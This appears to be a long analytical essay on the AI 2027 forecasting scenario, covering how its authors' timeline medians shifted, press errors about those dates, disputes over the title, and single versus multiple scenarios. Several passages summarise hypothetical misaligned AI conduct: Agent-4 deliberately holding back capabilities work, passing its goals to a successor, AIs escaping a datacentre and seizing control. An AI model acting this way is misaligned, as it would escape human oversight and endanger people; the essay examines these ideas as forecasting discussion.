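Kokotajlo's median was 2027 from December 2022 until February 2025, when he moved it to 2028, two months before AI 2027 was published. He moved it mainly because the argument behind the second method in the timelines forecast had convinced him. He suspected that the argument persuaded him because a slowdown in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, had already changed his intuitions.

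Lifland's dates, by contrast, moved earlier while the team was writing. He cited faster progress than he had expected and early results from the team's own model. He remembers one change, in mid-2024, as coming mainly from spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. The two forecasters' dates were eleven years apart when drafting began and three years apart at publication, so a little of their agreement may have come from working together rather than from new evidence.

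After publication both medians moved later, Kokotajlo's by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. In 2026 they moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports the change for the automated coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone resembles the superhuman coder, but the definitions differ, so their dates aren't directly comparable. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had assumed. Kokotajlo, impressed by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

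In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* as only slightly earlier. They had added two other ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, partly because they could not say what time horizon, if any, corresponds to one. One of the added methods is based on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other on company revenue.

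A much larger change followed on 10 November. Researchers from METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

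The group now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work down. A company reaches this point when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AGI, as the table defines it, arrives before 2028.

Outsiders reacted more cautiously. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo's remark that the intelligence explosion would be happening "in 2027 after all", but notes that Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence in METR's report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI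 and Google to argue that the tasks AI completes in real work are far shorter than AI 2027 or its authors' recent forecasts imply.

If the November estimate is right, the authors' dates are again close to the year in the title, less than a year after Kokotajlo's AGI median reached December 2030. No year in a title could have stayed accurate while the authors' beliefs changed this often. It is fairer to judge the title by whether it accurately conveyed what they believed in April 2025.

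### What the authors disclosed at publication

Alexander addressed the question directly in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast and answered, "Sort of no." Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028, and the other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and "because it would be annoying to change". In the same paragraph, Alexander described the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

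The scenario's website was less direct. Its introduction presents the story as the authors' "best guess", and at launch the qualification about the mode was in a footnote. Readers who came from Alexander's blog already knew about the later medians when they began the story, but those who followed a link straight to it saw "best guess" first.

The two descriptions also conflict on timing unless "best guess" means the modal year, which most readers would not have worked out on their own.

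Specialists immediately noticed the gap between the scenario's pace and its contributors' expectations. Harms wrote in his essay for MIRI that, with one possible exception, nobody associated with AI 2027 seemed to expect things to go as fast as the story. A commenter who appears to have been that exception replied that they didn't expect it either, and that their median for AGI was the second half of 2028.

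### The correction and the headlines

In November 2025 Kokotajlo posted that events were going somewhat slower than in the scenario. He added that the team's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication and were now a bit longer still. According to the AI Futures Project, his usual answer on timelines had become "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

On 22 November, nearly eight months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction "to prevent misunderstandings". This note, which gave 2027 as the authors' modal year and called their medians "somewhat longer", put the qualification where every reader would see it. "Somewhat" is a fair description of Kokotajlo's one-year gap, but hardly of Lifland's four-year gap.

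At the end of December the AI Futures Project published a new model of AI timelines, and newspapers reported that its forecasters had pushed back their date for the end of the world. In a January post, the group complained of three kinds of mistake in the coverage, naming articles in the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* and also attributing some of the errors to the *Washington Post*.

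It said the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had wrongly implied that the authors were confident a milestone such as AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors had never been confident of this, and they pointed to several places in AI 2027 where they stressed their uncertainty.

Another mistake was to compare dates of different kinds. The *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* compared the old modal year with a date that the new model produces with every input set to its median. The *Washington Post* also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. If a reporter gave the invented forecaster's mode (2027) one year and median (late 2029) the next, the forecaster would seem to have moved the event back by more than two years, even though none of the probabilities had changed.

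Third, four of the newspapers mistakenly presented the opening prediction on the group's interactive website as Kokotajlo's view, though it was based on Lifland's inputs. In January 2026 Lifland's own median for AGI was about four years later than Kokotajlo's. The model's raw output wasn't Lifland's considered opinion either. His median was about a year and a half earlier than that output because he thought the model made takeoff too slow.

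The authors accepted part of the blame. They said comparing the mode with the median was wrong but "tricky", since they hadn't reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Although a label on the website identified the inputs as Lifland's, they changed the default to Kokotajlo's.

One of the accusations may be too harsh. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is apparently the *Guardian*'s story under almost the same headline. The *Examiner*'s text describes 2027 as the team's "most likely" guess for fully autonomous coding and mentions that some members had longer timelines. If the *Guardian* printed the same sentence, its reporter included the central qualification. The headline was worse than the article, because it suggests that the forecaster delayed the event when he had only changed his estimate of when it might happen.

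The error continued after the January post. In October 2026, Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034 that January. His median had actually moved from 2028 at publication to December 2030 by then, a shift of two and a half years rather than seven, and 2034 doesn't match any median in his published record. The article also presented the change as current news, although Kokotajlo and his colleagues had announced earlier dates in April and August.

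People who knew the project well made similar mistakes. The summary of a sympathetic podcast interview, posted on a forum where many of the scenario's first readers gather, gave 2027 as Kokotajlo's median for superintelligence when the scenario was published. His median for AGI, the earlier milestone, was already 2028. Another forum user, who had evaluated the scenario's progress, wrote that the authors had always called it faster than their mode. One of the authors replied that they had called it faster than their median, and that most of their modes had been around 2027 or 2028. That reply was itself less precise than the paragraph on the website, which gives only 2027.

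### Arguments over the title

Some critics think the choice of 2027 was disingenuous. In a forum discussion after the January post, one reader asked why the authors had picked that year when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The reader thought 2029 or 2030 was the natural choice.

Someone replied that using the mode is fine as long as the forecaster says so and the year falls roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles of their distribution. This standard allows fast or slow scenarios but excludes dates the forecaster considers a remote possibility. The year 2027 seems to have narrowly met it at publication. Alexander's description puts the story near the 20th percentile, counting from the earliest date, and one of the forecasters gave a 20–25% chance of AGI by 2027 in a forum comment from about that time. By January 2026, Lifland's median was 2035, so 2027 may no longer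 have met the standard for him.

The reader's alternative, putting the median year in the title, would be less likely to name the right year, since the invented forecaster gives 2029 a 12% probability and 2027 a 20% probability. But the event would be about as likely to come before the median year as after it, whereas if it doesn't happen in the modal year, it will usually come later. The better choice depends on how people read the title. 2027 suits those who take it to mean "the likeliest year", but 2029 suits those who take it to mean "about when they expect this", which is surely the more common reading.

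Another objection concerns what happens if 2027 passes without the predicted events. A critic who dislikes trading timelines wrote that the title sacrificed credibility "on the altar of pretending to be a prophet", and that more cooperative people would suffer for it. On this view, a failed date damages the credibility of everyone who warns about AI, including those who never gave a date. *My AI Predictions for 2027* predicts that by the end of that year most people will accept that language models have reached a plateau. If that happens, few commentators will remember that 2027 was a mode.

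A different forum user doubted that another year would have helped. The user argued that if AI is plainly transforming the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it is not, "AI 2029" would have looked foolish as well. This seems right about the extreme cases, but it overlooks the middle one, in which a superhuman coder appears in 2029, the authors' medians turn out to be good, and the public remembers only that the authors were wrong.

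One forum commenter warned of exhaustion and of crying wolf, and asked whether the authors had really believed in such a short timeline or had chosen it to frighten people. Kokotajlo, one of the authors, answered that he had believed it and that his median had since moved to the end of 2028. His published record supports him, since his median was 2027 for the whole first year of drafting. There is no evidence that the team invented an early date for effect.

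The work of rewriting explains why the dates in the plot didn't change, but it explains the title less well, because a title is easy to change before publication. The team ran a survey to choose the name. One of the authors said that they had called the text "our scenario" for much of its development, that the final name wasn't his first choice, and that they would probably have changed it if a critic they had consulted had objected. Leaving the year out of the title would have removed only part of the problem, since the story would still have been set in 2027, but it was probably the part that most people remember.

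Renaming the scenario became harder after publication. A forum user urged the authors to adopt something like "If AI was 2027", arguing that people judge public figures by an old picture of them, so when that picture is updated, years of small revisions look like one sudden retreat. The author who replied, evidently Kokotajlo, shared the worry but thought a new name was a lot of trouble just to repeat what they had said from the start. He said the team was working on a second scenario, "AI 2032", to represent Lifland's median.

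The AI Futures Project's list of posts from December 2025 to October 2026 includes no scenario with that name. In July 2026 the group instead published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo told Lawfare was "not a prediction, it's a recommendation". The title follows the pattern of *AI 2027*, but the year has a different meaning, and readers who learned to take the number as a forecast will now expect superintelligence in 2040.

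The strongest defence of the title applies whether or not 2027 is the most likely year. The AI Futures Project holds that people should prepare for AGI to arrive soon because it might. Anyone who plans to be ready by the median date has a 50% chance of being too late, which is a poor policy if being late is catastrophic. A government that thinks there is a 25% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 has good reason to study what that year might look like, even if it expects 2029.

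This argument justifies publishing a fast scenario only if it is labelled as fast. A flood map of a rare storm is useful to a town because the legend marks the storm as rare. The introduction to AI 2027 instead offered a best guess and gave predictive accuracy as the goal. The authors can defend the title as a warning about an early possibility or as their most likely year, and both defences are sound, but readers need to know which is meant before deciding how much to worry.

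### Whether the title misled readers

No survey seems to have asked ordinary readers what they took "AI 2027" to mean, so the evidence comes from people who wrote about it. Newspapers, a content site, a friendly podcast summary and a careful forum evaluator all got the authors' dates wrong, and most treated 2027 as a firmer or more central forecast than it was. Several of them were sympathetic, so hostility can't explain this. The January post is a biased source because the authors chose its examples, but the other errors don't depend on it.

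The authors bear some responsibility for this. They disclosed the later medians on the day of publication, and nothing in the record suggests they meant to hide them. But the disclosure was in a blog post and a footnote, and the people to whom the medians mattered most were the least likely to read either. A footnote would probably have been enough for the few thousand specialists who follow this kind of work, but the project had almost a million visitors in the first weeks. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "blew up bigger than expected", and in August 2026 Lifland conceded that the name had drawn more attention to the date than the team had expected.

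Journalists are responsible for the rest. By January 2026 the introduction contained the paragraph about the mode, and a reporter writing about a change in a forecast should find out what the old forecast was. Attributing Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo was careless, because the page identified them as Lifland's. Comparing the old mode with the new median became much harder to excuse after 27 January, when the authors set out their old medians in one place.

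The authors may have repeated the problem in November 2026 with an update whose full title reads "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the post, they give a likely date for the superhuman AI researcher, allow for a deliberate slowdown and put the probability of AGI before 2028 at 35–65%. Mowshowitz did not object to taking 2027 seriously, but he worried that people were treating full superintelligence in that year "as a baseline scenario rather than a possibility". This time the qualifications at least appeared on the same page as the main forecast. In April 2025 the authors could have done the same by adding a line under the title that gave their medians, which ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s.

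## One story or several

If the authors' median forecasts had appeared under the title, readers would have known that 2027 was an early date, but they would still have had only one account of how AI gets to superintelligence. Some critics object to the single account more than to the year. They argue that presenting one path makes that future look inevitable, hides the choices that lead to it and may help bring it about.

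### Inevitability and human choice

Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, made this objection in a post soon after publication. Jessica Dai reprinted it in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, along with a conversation between the two. Huang called the attempt to predict AI outcomes accurately "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She argued that readers who had thought little about AI would see the authors' forecasting credentials and conclude that the events were more or less inevitable. The authors had written in a footnote that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". Huang asked why, then, they hadn't pointed out where people could change the course of events. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the scenario depressing.

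The story has one prominent decision, the committee's vote on Agent-4. Huang thought it bleak that the choice between human extinction and a flourishing future depends on whether the vote is 6–4 or 4–6. She also complained that companies in the story replace workers with AI as if nobody had to decide to do it. Dai compared AI 2027 with climate science, where researchers usually present projections along with recommended actions. She thought AI 2027 was like a climate scientist writing *The Ministry for the Future*, Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about global warming, and doing nothing more.

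Huang reports that Kokotajlo replied to her post, saying the team didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to have that much influence. He said a positive vision and policy recommendations would follow, and people would understand them better after seeing where things were heading by default. He also believed there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than a few powerful people using their influence in private. Huang thought he probably underrated his own influence, and asked why the team hadn't waited to publish the forecast and recommendations together.

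She was probably right about his influence. By the time Marcus reviewed the scenario, Vice President Vance had claimed to have read it, and on 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee. Her point about publishing the forecast and recommendations together is harder to judge, because the recommendations took another fifteen months and nobody would have read the forecast in the meantime.

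### Could the story help to bring itself about?

Marcus shares the wish behind AI 2027 to slow the race to build superhuman AI, but he thinks the scenario is speeding it up. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by persuading investors that general AI is near, and he considers the scenario practically free marketing for them. He thinks its plot of Chinese theft and American alarm feeds the worst fears of hawks in both countries, who will then give more money and power to the companies moving fastest and less to safety. He also thinks that frightening people with superintelligence makes it look unstoppable and achievable only by today's companies.

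Marcus adds that the authors never considered working with China, and proposes a joint research effort on safety modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Both of the story's endings do include a deal between the two countries, but each deal comes late and at least one side's AI is misaligned, so neither resembles his proposal.

When Kokotajlo spoke with jasmi.news, Sun asked him whether AIs trained on text that includes AI 2027 might learn from it that AIs take over. He dismissed the worry, comparing it to finding raccoons living in the machinery of a moon rocket. He said the engineers should remove the raccoons, but nobody should board a rocket built so carelessly.

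He took the other version more seriously, and said it "does keep me up at night a bit". AI companies might put the scenario in their pitches to investors, or cite China and less careful rivals as reasons to cut corners on safety. He replied that the companies would find another justification without this one, and that the public needs to know where AI is heading. Keeping quiet, he said, would be like refusing to tell passengers that their bus is heading for a cliff for fear that the driver will hit the accelerator.

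The two defences are compatible if the companies already believed most of the story and the public had never thought about it. Otherwise, a story too weak to affect companies might be too weak to affect anyone. Kokotajlo does say that many people at AI companies expect something more or less like AI 2027. But this leaves out governments, and his defence is weakest there, because many officials had thought less about AI than the companies had and have much more power than ordinary readers. Marcus's point about hawks applies to governments.

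A simple model shows how a forecast could make itself true. Suppose that a government values the possible results of its decision as follows.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 8 | 3 |

If the government thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will race, slowing down is worth 10 − 10*p* on average and racing is worth 8 − 5*p*. Slowing down is better if *p* is below 40%. A scenario that raises the government's estimate from 30% to 50% therefore changes its decision from slowing down to racing. If the rival reads the same scenario and reasons in the same way, both race, and the forecast comes true partly because both governments believed it.

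A second lesson of the race ending is that the winner loses control of its own AI. A government that accepts this might value racing at 2 if the rival slows down and at −5 if both race. Racing is then worth 2 − 7*p*. For every possible *p*, this is less than 10 − 10*p*, the value of slowing down, so the government slows down whatever it expects its rival to do. The effect of AI 2027 on a government depends on whether officials remember the theft of Agent-2 or the ending. Marcus fears that they remember the theft, and Kokotajlo hopes that they remember the ending. Neither offers evidence about what officials took from the scenario.

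### Several stories without probabilities

Huang and Dai still wanted people to think about the future. Dai suggested a version that let readers explore many branches and see which actions led to which outcomes, and both thought a single narrative was at least more informative than a bare number on a prediction market.

In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell began to give managers several stories about the future instead of one forecast. One possibility they described was a sharp rise in the price of oil, which happened in 1973. They presented each story as something the company should be ready for and attached no probabilities. Peter Schwartz, who later ran scenario planning at Shell, explained in *The Art of the Long View* (1991) that managers who know which scenario is most probable are tempted to take only that one seriously. He also warned against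 writing exactly three scenarios, because people treat the middle one as the forecast.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, produced a set of AI scenarios of this kind while the AI Futures Project was writing its single story. CFG consulted Kokotajlo and Lifland, among other experts. CFG says it began with 25 developments that could change important decisions about AI, then cut them to nine by removing those that mainly caused the others or resulted from them. It dropped job losses, for instance, because these depend largely on what AI can do.

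They phrased the nine as yes-or-no questions. Four concern the technology: whether AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks, whether AI can at least triple the speed of AI research, whether guardrails prevent catastrophic misuse, and whether anyone knows how to align AIs too capable for people to check. Three concern who has it: whether America's lead over China is less than a year, whether one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else, and whether the weights of a very large model are public. The last two concern governments: whether America's and China's are in an escalating race, and whether at least 20 countries have signed a binding safety agreement.

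Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The researchers looked for pairs or triplets of answers that they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and discarded the many sets that contained them. They describe four exclusions, and the last column gives the number of combinations each would remove.

| Excluded combination | Reason | Number removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI can't speed up AI research threefold, and alignment is unsolved | Alignment matters less if AI remains less capable | 128 |
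| The two governments race, but AI can't speed up research threefold | Governments would not race without that gain | 128 |
| One developer is far ahead, America's lead over China is small, and there is no agreement | They can't all be true at present | 64 |
| Powerful models are public, and nobody misuses them on a large scale | Misuse is more relevant to policy | 128 |

Some combinations fall under more than one exclusion, so the four together remove 302 and leave 210. The researchers then grouped similar combinations, asking each time whether changing one answer would alter the story in a way that mattered to a policymaker. This gave them ten narratives, which they wrote year by year. Narratives that began alike shared an opening until some event separated them. The experts' comments led to further changes. The arms race had originally ended in acute conflict, but the experts thought a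 long standoff was also plausible, so the team wrote both.

CFG's *The future of AI* has five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and in whether one developer or many control the technology. In the Plateau scenario, companies run short of good training data, and in early 2027 the leading one gambles on a final, enormous training run. In one ending, the new model disappoints, AI shares collapse and people settle for useful but limited tools. In the other, the model succeeds, a rival releases a similar one for anyone to download, and a research group removes its safeguards, which sets off a wave of cyberattacks.

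This set shows readers where events might have gone differently, which AI 2027 does at only one point. But many of the researchers' judgements don't show in the finished stories, including the third exclusion. It excludes the combination of one developer being far ahead and America's lead over China being less than a year. Under CFG's own definitions, a Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would meet both conditions, so the exclusion removes futures in which China is clearly ahead and no agreement exists.

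The researchers say they made the fourth exclusion for relevance, not because the combination was unlikely. The number of bad endings among the ten therefore reflects what CFG thought policymakers should consider and doesn't indicate how probable a bad ending is. The researchers considered giving each scenario a likelihood but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to appreciate every possibility. They still call scenarios without disruption "unlikely" in their summary and claim that no business-as-usual scenario exists. A set of stories, like a single story, can make a conclusion look inevitable if every story in it shares that conclusion.

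Readers also get less detail when a forecast covers several scenarios. CFG covers about two years of events in a few paragraphs for each ending of Plateau, while AI 2027 has a chapter for each month of 2027. The researchers acknowledge that grouping the combinations removed some nuances. They also name no best guess, so a power company that has to decide now whether to build for a Plateau or for the fastest scenario gets no help.

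### The argument in climate research

Climate researchers argued over the same choice 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions. The team that wrote them, led by Nebojsa Nakicenovic, described them all as equally sound and gave them no probabilities.

In *Nature* in 2001, the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that people who have to manage risks need probabilities, and that if experts didn't supply them, others with less knowledge would make up their own. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely is not neutral, because the result depends on which possibilities one counts. Future warming, for example, depends on both emissions and how sensitive the climate is to them. If every emissions path is equally likely, and so is every level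 of sensitivity, amounts of warming in the middle of the range are more likely than those at its ends, because more combinations produce them.

Two dice work in the same way. The total can be any of 11 numbers from 2 to 12. Someone who treats these totals as equally likely will put the chance of rolling 10 or more at 27%, since three of the 11 qualify. The right answer is 17%, which comes from treating the faces of each die as equally likely. Nobody knows which assumption is right for emissions, and a reader given AI scenarios without probabilities has the same problem.

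Arnulf Grübler and Nakicenovic replied in *Nature* that scenarios of society differ from measurements in natural science. Nobody can repeat the twenty-first century and count how often each path occurs, and future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet. Grübler and Nakicenovic feared that probabilities would replace real uncertainty with an artificial expert consensus.

Both sides had a point, and they were partly talking about different kinds of uncertainty. It isn't useful to tell a government that there is a 30% chance it will sign a treaty, because the government is the one deciding. It needs to know how likely a disaster is with and without the treaty. Those conditional probabilities would also answer much of Huang's objection, because they would show readers what a decision changes. For AI 2027, this would mean giving the probability that humans keep control if the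 committee votes to continue, and the probability if it votes to slow down. Outsiders, such as the power company, also need to know how likely each decision is.

A later dispute shows what can happen when scenarios come without probabilities. Climate modellers had widely used a very high emissions path called RCP8.5, one of a set of four. In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained that scientists, journalists and policymakers were treating it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen without new climate policies. Its developers had intended it as a high-end case, and it required coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters warned that presenting the worst case as the likeliest could encourage defeatism, a concern close to Huang's. The IPCC's 2021 report still attached no probabilities to its scenarios in general, but it noted that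 the likelihood of such high emissions was considered low.

The climate scenario RCP8.5 was published alongside three lower-emissions scenarios, and people still took it for the forecast. The same could have happened to a fast AI scenario published alongside two slower ones, particularly if the fast one was the most dramatic. Publishing several scenarios is therefore not enough unless each is labeled with how much weight it deserves.

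The philosopher Toby Ord makes a related case about dates in his essay *Broad Timelines*, arguing from a distribution of possible dates for advanced AI instead of a single one. Someone who does this can still use stories if each one represents a share of the distribution. The invented forecaster from the earlier table could divide the distribution into three parts, with a story for each.

| First superhuman coder | Probability | What a story would illustrate |
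|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 25% | Governments have almost no time to prepare |
| 2028 to 2030 | 37% | New laws and safety methods might be ready |
| 2031 or later, or never | 38% | Present companies and policies may have changed completely |

Each probability covers all the outcomes in its row, and the story is one example of them. A reader would learn that the 2027 story represents outcomes with a combined probability of one quarter, and that a plan that works only in that row has a three-in-four chance of failing. The writers would have to produce three stories and defend the three numbers.

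### What several stories do to people's uncertainty

Psychologists have tested whether reading or writing several scenarios makes people's uncertainty more realistic. People usually estimate unknown quantities with ranges that are too narrow, so wider ranges tend to be an improvement.

In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who had worked with Shell's planners, asked business students for confidence ranges before and after they worked with scenarios. The ranges widened when the scenarios were plausible but narrowed when they were extreme, apparently because the students dismissed the extreme scenarios and became surer of their original views.

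Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) compared forecasts by people who had first read one scenario, conflicting scenarios or none. Those who read conflicting scenarios gave wider ranges. But reading any scenarios also made people more confident in their forecasts, so the same person could give a wider range and still be more confident in the forecast.

Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995) asked people to explain how an event might turn out and then to judge how likely various outcomes were. Explaining one outcome made it seem more likely. Explaining a second reduced this bias only if the second was plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first.

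Reading several AI scenarios could rightly make a reader less sure about the date of an event while also making the reader overestimate the probability of every outcome described. In Tetlock's exercises, experts who worked through many scenarios ended with probabilities that added up to more than 100%. This is consistent with studies in which scenarios widened people's ranges for a single quantity, such as the year in which something will happen. A range can widen without affecting any other estimate, but probabilities for competing outcomes must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. Asking readers to divide 100 points among the scenarios and "something else" would prevent the overestimation.

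None of these experiments used a text as long as AI 2027, but they suggest that the choice of the second story matters more than the number of stories.

### The second ending and the branches

The AI Futures Project's second story was the slowdown ending. Lifland told AXRP that the team included it because they wanted to know what success would look like and which decisions separated it from disaster, and because they worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were.

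Going by the experiments, the second ending could make readers less certain that humanity dies, but it can't make them less certain about when superhuman AI arrives, which is the question that attracted the most attention. Readers see the same dates up to the committee's vote, whichever ending follows.

The slowdown ending may also be too implausible to help much. Max Harms, in his review for MIRI, thought it depended on optimistic miracles and wasn't meant to be realistic. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for some time to write a better ending that gave humanity more than two or three months to solve alignment, but couldn't make the politics believable. The authors considered the race ending more likely, but the website offers the two as equal choices, so a reader could easily assume the odds are even. Lifland said the authors disagreed on the probabilities, but they could have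 shown the range beside the two buttons.

Neither ending covers a future in which misaligned AIs take over and leave people alive. Lifland told AXRP that he gave less than a 50% chance that misaligned AIs in control of the world would kill all humans, and that many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the story. By their own estimates, such a future was about as likely as the extinction they described.

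Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that more scenarios would cure the illusion of certainty by showing people a whole tree of them. The team ran a contest that drew about 15 entries, most of very low quality. He marked one down because life went on as normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacked its way out of a datacentre, and another because a speech by the Pope led the world to unite. He preferred work like Rudolf Laine's *The History of the Future*, which goes year by year and covers politics and ordinary life as well as technology. Lifland was also disappointed by the alternative scenarios people sent in, especially given how much attention AI 2027 had received.

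The main reason is probably the amount of work, since five people spent months on AI 2027 and few outsiders could spend nearly as long. The contest's judges also scored entries for plausibility, and people who have just written their best guess will tend to find similar futures more plausible. A contest like that can improve coverage of futures close to the original scenario but is unlikely to extend it much further.

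A workshop exercise that Kokotajlo described worked better. Participants each had three hours to write a scenario, and the organisers then taped the scenarios to a wall from fastest to slowest. Visitors could see how widely the group's expectations varied. In an afternoon, the exercise produced a rough distribution of dates with a story at each point.

At the time of that interview, in 2025, the team was working on two more branches of AI 2027 that would split from the main story earlier than the existing endings do. This would have addressed the problem of the shared dates. One branch would show what might happen if governments followed the team's advice. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, by Steven Veld, and in July the advice appeared as a separate scenario with its own title and dates.

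### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026, after working mostly on it for a year. In the announcement, the group describes its recommendation as "plausible enough to aim for". In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it until 2040.

Lifland agreed with AXRP's interviewer that in the slowdown ending, the team had predicted what governments would do and hoped that the technical work on alignment would succeed, whereas in AI 2040 it would hope for good decisions by governments and predict how the technical work would go.

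This addresses much of Huang and Dai's complaint. Dai asked what the authors would change if they had the power, and AI 2040 is a detailed answer. By giving two dates for the arrival of superintelligence, 2030 by default and 2040 with a deal, it also presents the timing as something governments can influence. It offers much less to readers who don't run a government, but Huang wanted people to notice their own part in the future.

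It is still one path. A plan can be worth recommending even if governments are unlikely to adopt it, but readers need at least a rough estimate of how likely adoption is to decide how much effort to put into the plan and what to prepare in case it fails. Kokotajlo evidently has an estimate, since he told Lawfare that he had already changed it. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that July also covered the most likely alternatives, both good and disastrous.

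Critics have already begun to treat the plan in AI 2040 as a position in a political dispute. Semafor reported criticism from accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people could enjoy AI's benefits only if they avoided its risks. An accelerationist who thinks the risk is small has no reason to accept a ten-year delay, however detailed the plan is. The disagreement is about a forecast of the default path to 2030, and AI 2040 depends on that forecast as much as AI 2027 did.

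## What writing a concrete story shows that a probability does not

The AI Futures Project has conceded parts of most of these objections but has kept writing detailed stories. Lifland accepts that detail makes a forecast less likely to be right, but thinks it is worth including because other people can then say which part is wrong. He complained to AXRP that people who warned of "some sort of AI takeover" weren't working out what one would look like.

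### What a single probability leaves out

Suppose two forecasters each give a 20% chance of an AI takeover by 2035. They can agree on that figure for opposite reasons.

| | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| An AI capable of taking over exists in time | 90% | 25% |
| It is misaligned, if it exists | 25% | 90% |
| Nobody stops it, if it is misaligned | 90% | 90% |
| Takeover by 2035 | 20% | 20% |

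If a company built such an AI tomorrow, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 22.5% and the second's to 81%. The second forecaster therefore has a much stronger reason to oppose anyone building it.

The table shows this disagreement without a story. A writer who has to date and describe the takeover must make many more choices. These are some of the choices in AI 2027.

| What the writer must decide | Choice in AI 2027 |
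|---|---|
| Who leads, and by how much | OpenBrain, with other companies 3 to 9 months behind |
| What the AI wants | Power, resources and other things useful for almost any purpose |
| Who notices | OpenBrain's own researchers, then the public through a leaked memo |
| What governments do | China steals Agent-2, and American officials join the committee that votes on Agent-4 |
| When the takeover happens | Humans can no longer prevent it by the end of 2027, and the AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030 |

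The last row shows that the original forecast is ambiguous. Someone who gives a probability of takeover "by 2028" has to specify whether takeover means the loss of control or the killing, which happen more than two years apart in the scenario.

Each choice also gives readers something to question, and their questions can expose gaps that a probability alone would not show. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for AXRP, asked why Agent-4 manages to align its successor almost on the first attempt when humans find alignment so hard. Lifland replied that Agent-4 deliberately holds back its work on capabilities to gain time, and that it probably puts at least 1,000 times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could. He added that an AI may find it easier to pass on goals it already has than humans find it to instil different ones. Filan then asked why a superintelligence would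 wait two years before killing everyone. Lifland answered that it wants robots and factories that can run without people, but he admitted that the team hadn't thought much about the exact timing.

Marcus thinks the story conceals gaps as well. In his review, he thanked the novelist Ewan Morrison for helping him spot the literary techniques that hide them. One is to switch from technology to politics where a technical explanation is due, so that readers learn about Agent-3 from a briefing for the President but never learn how anyone built it. He also objected that Agent-2 improves by training on synthetic data, which companies can produce for mathematics and code because they can check the answers, whereas they can't check answers about how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy.

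His second complaint supports the defence, because he could make it only after the authors had committed to synthetic data. The first is harder to answer. Readers shouldn't need a novelist's help to see that a step is missing, and those caught up in the plot may feel that the authors have explained how Agent-3 works when they have only described people reacting to it.

### Ideas that came from writing and playing

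Kokotajlo says that he learned things by writing scenarios that he wouldn't otherwise have thought about. In his favourite early example, from 2021, he was working year by year and reached a point where hundreds of millions of people talked to chatbots. He realised that people would ask the chatbots how they felt. In *What 2026 looks like*, companies respond by training the chatbots to repeat an approved line. Users find this dull and get around it, and the chatbots end up talking about what pains and pleases them and wishing for harmony between humans and AIs.

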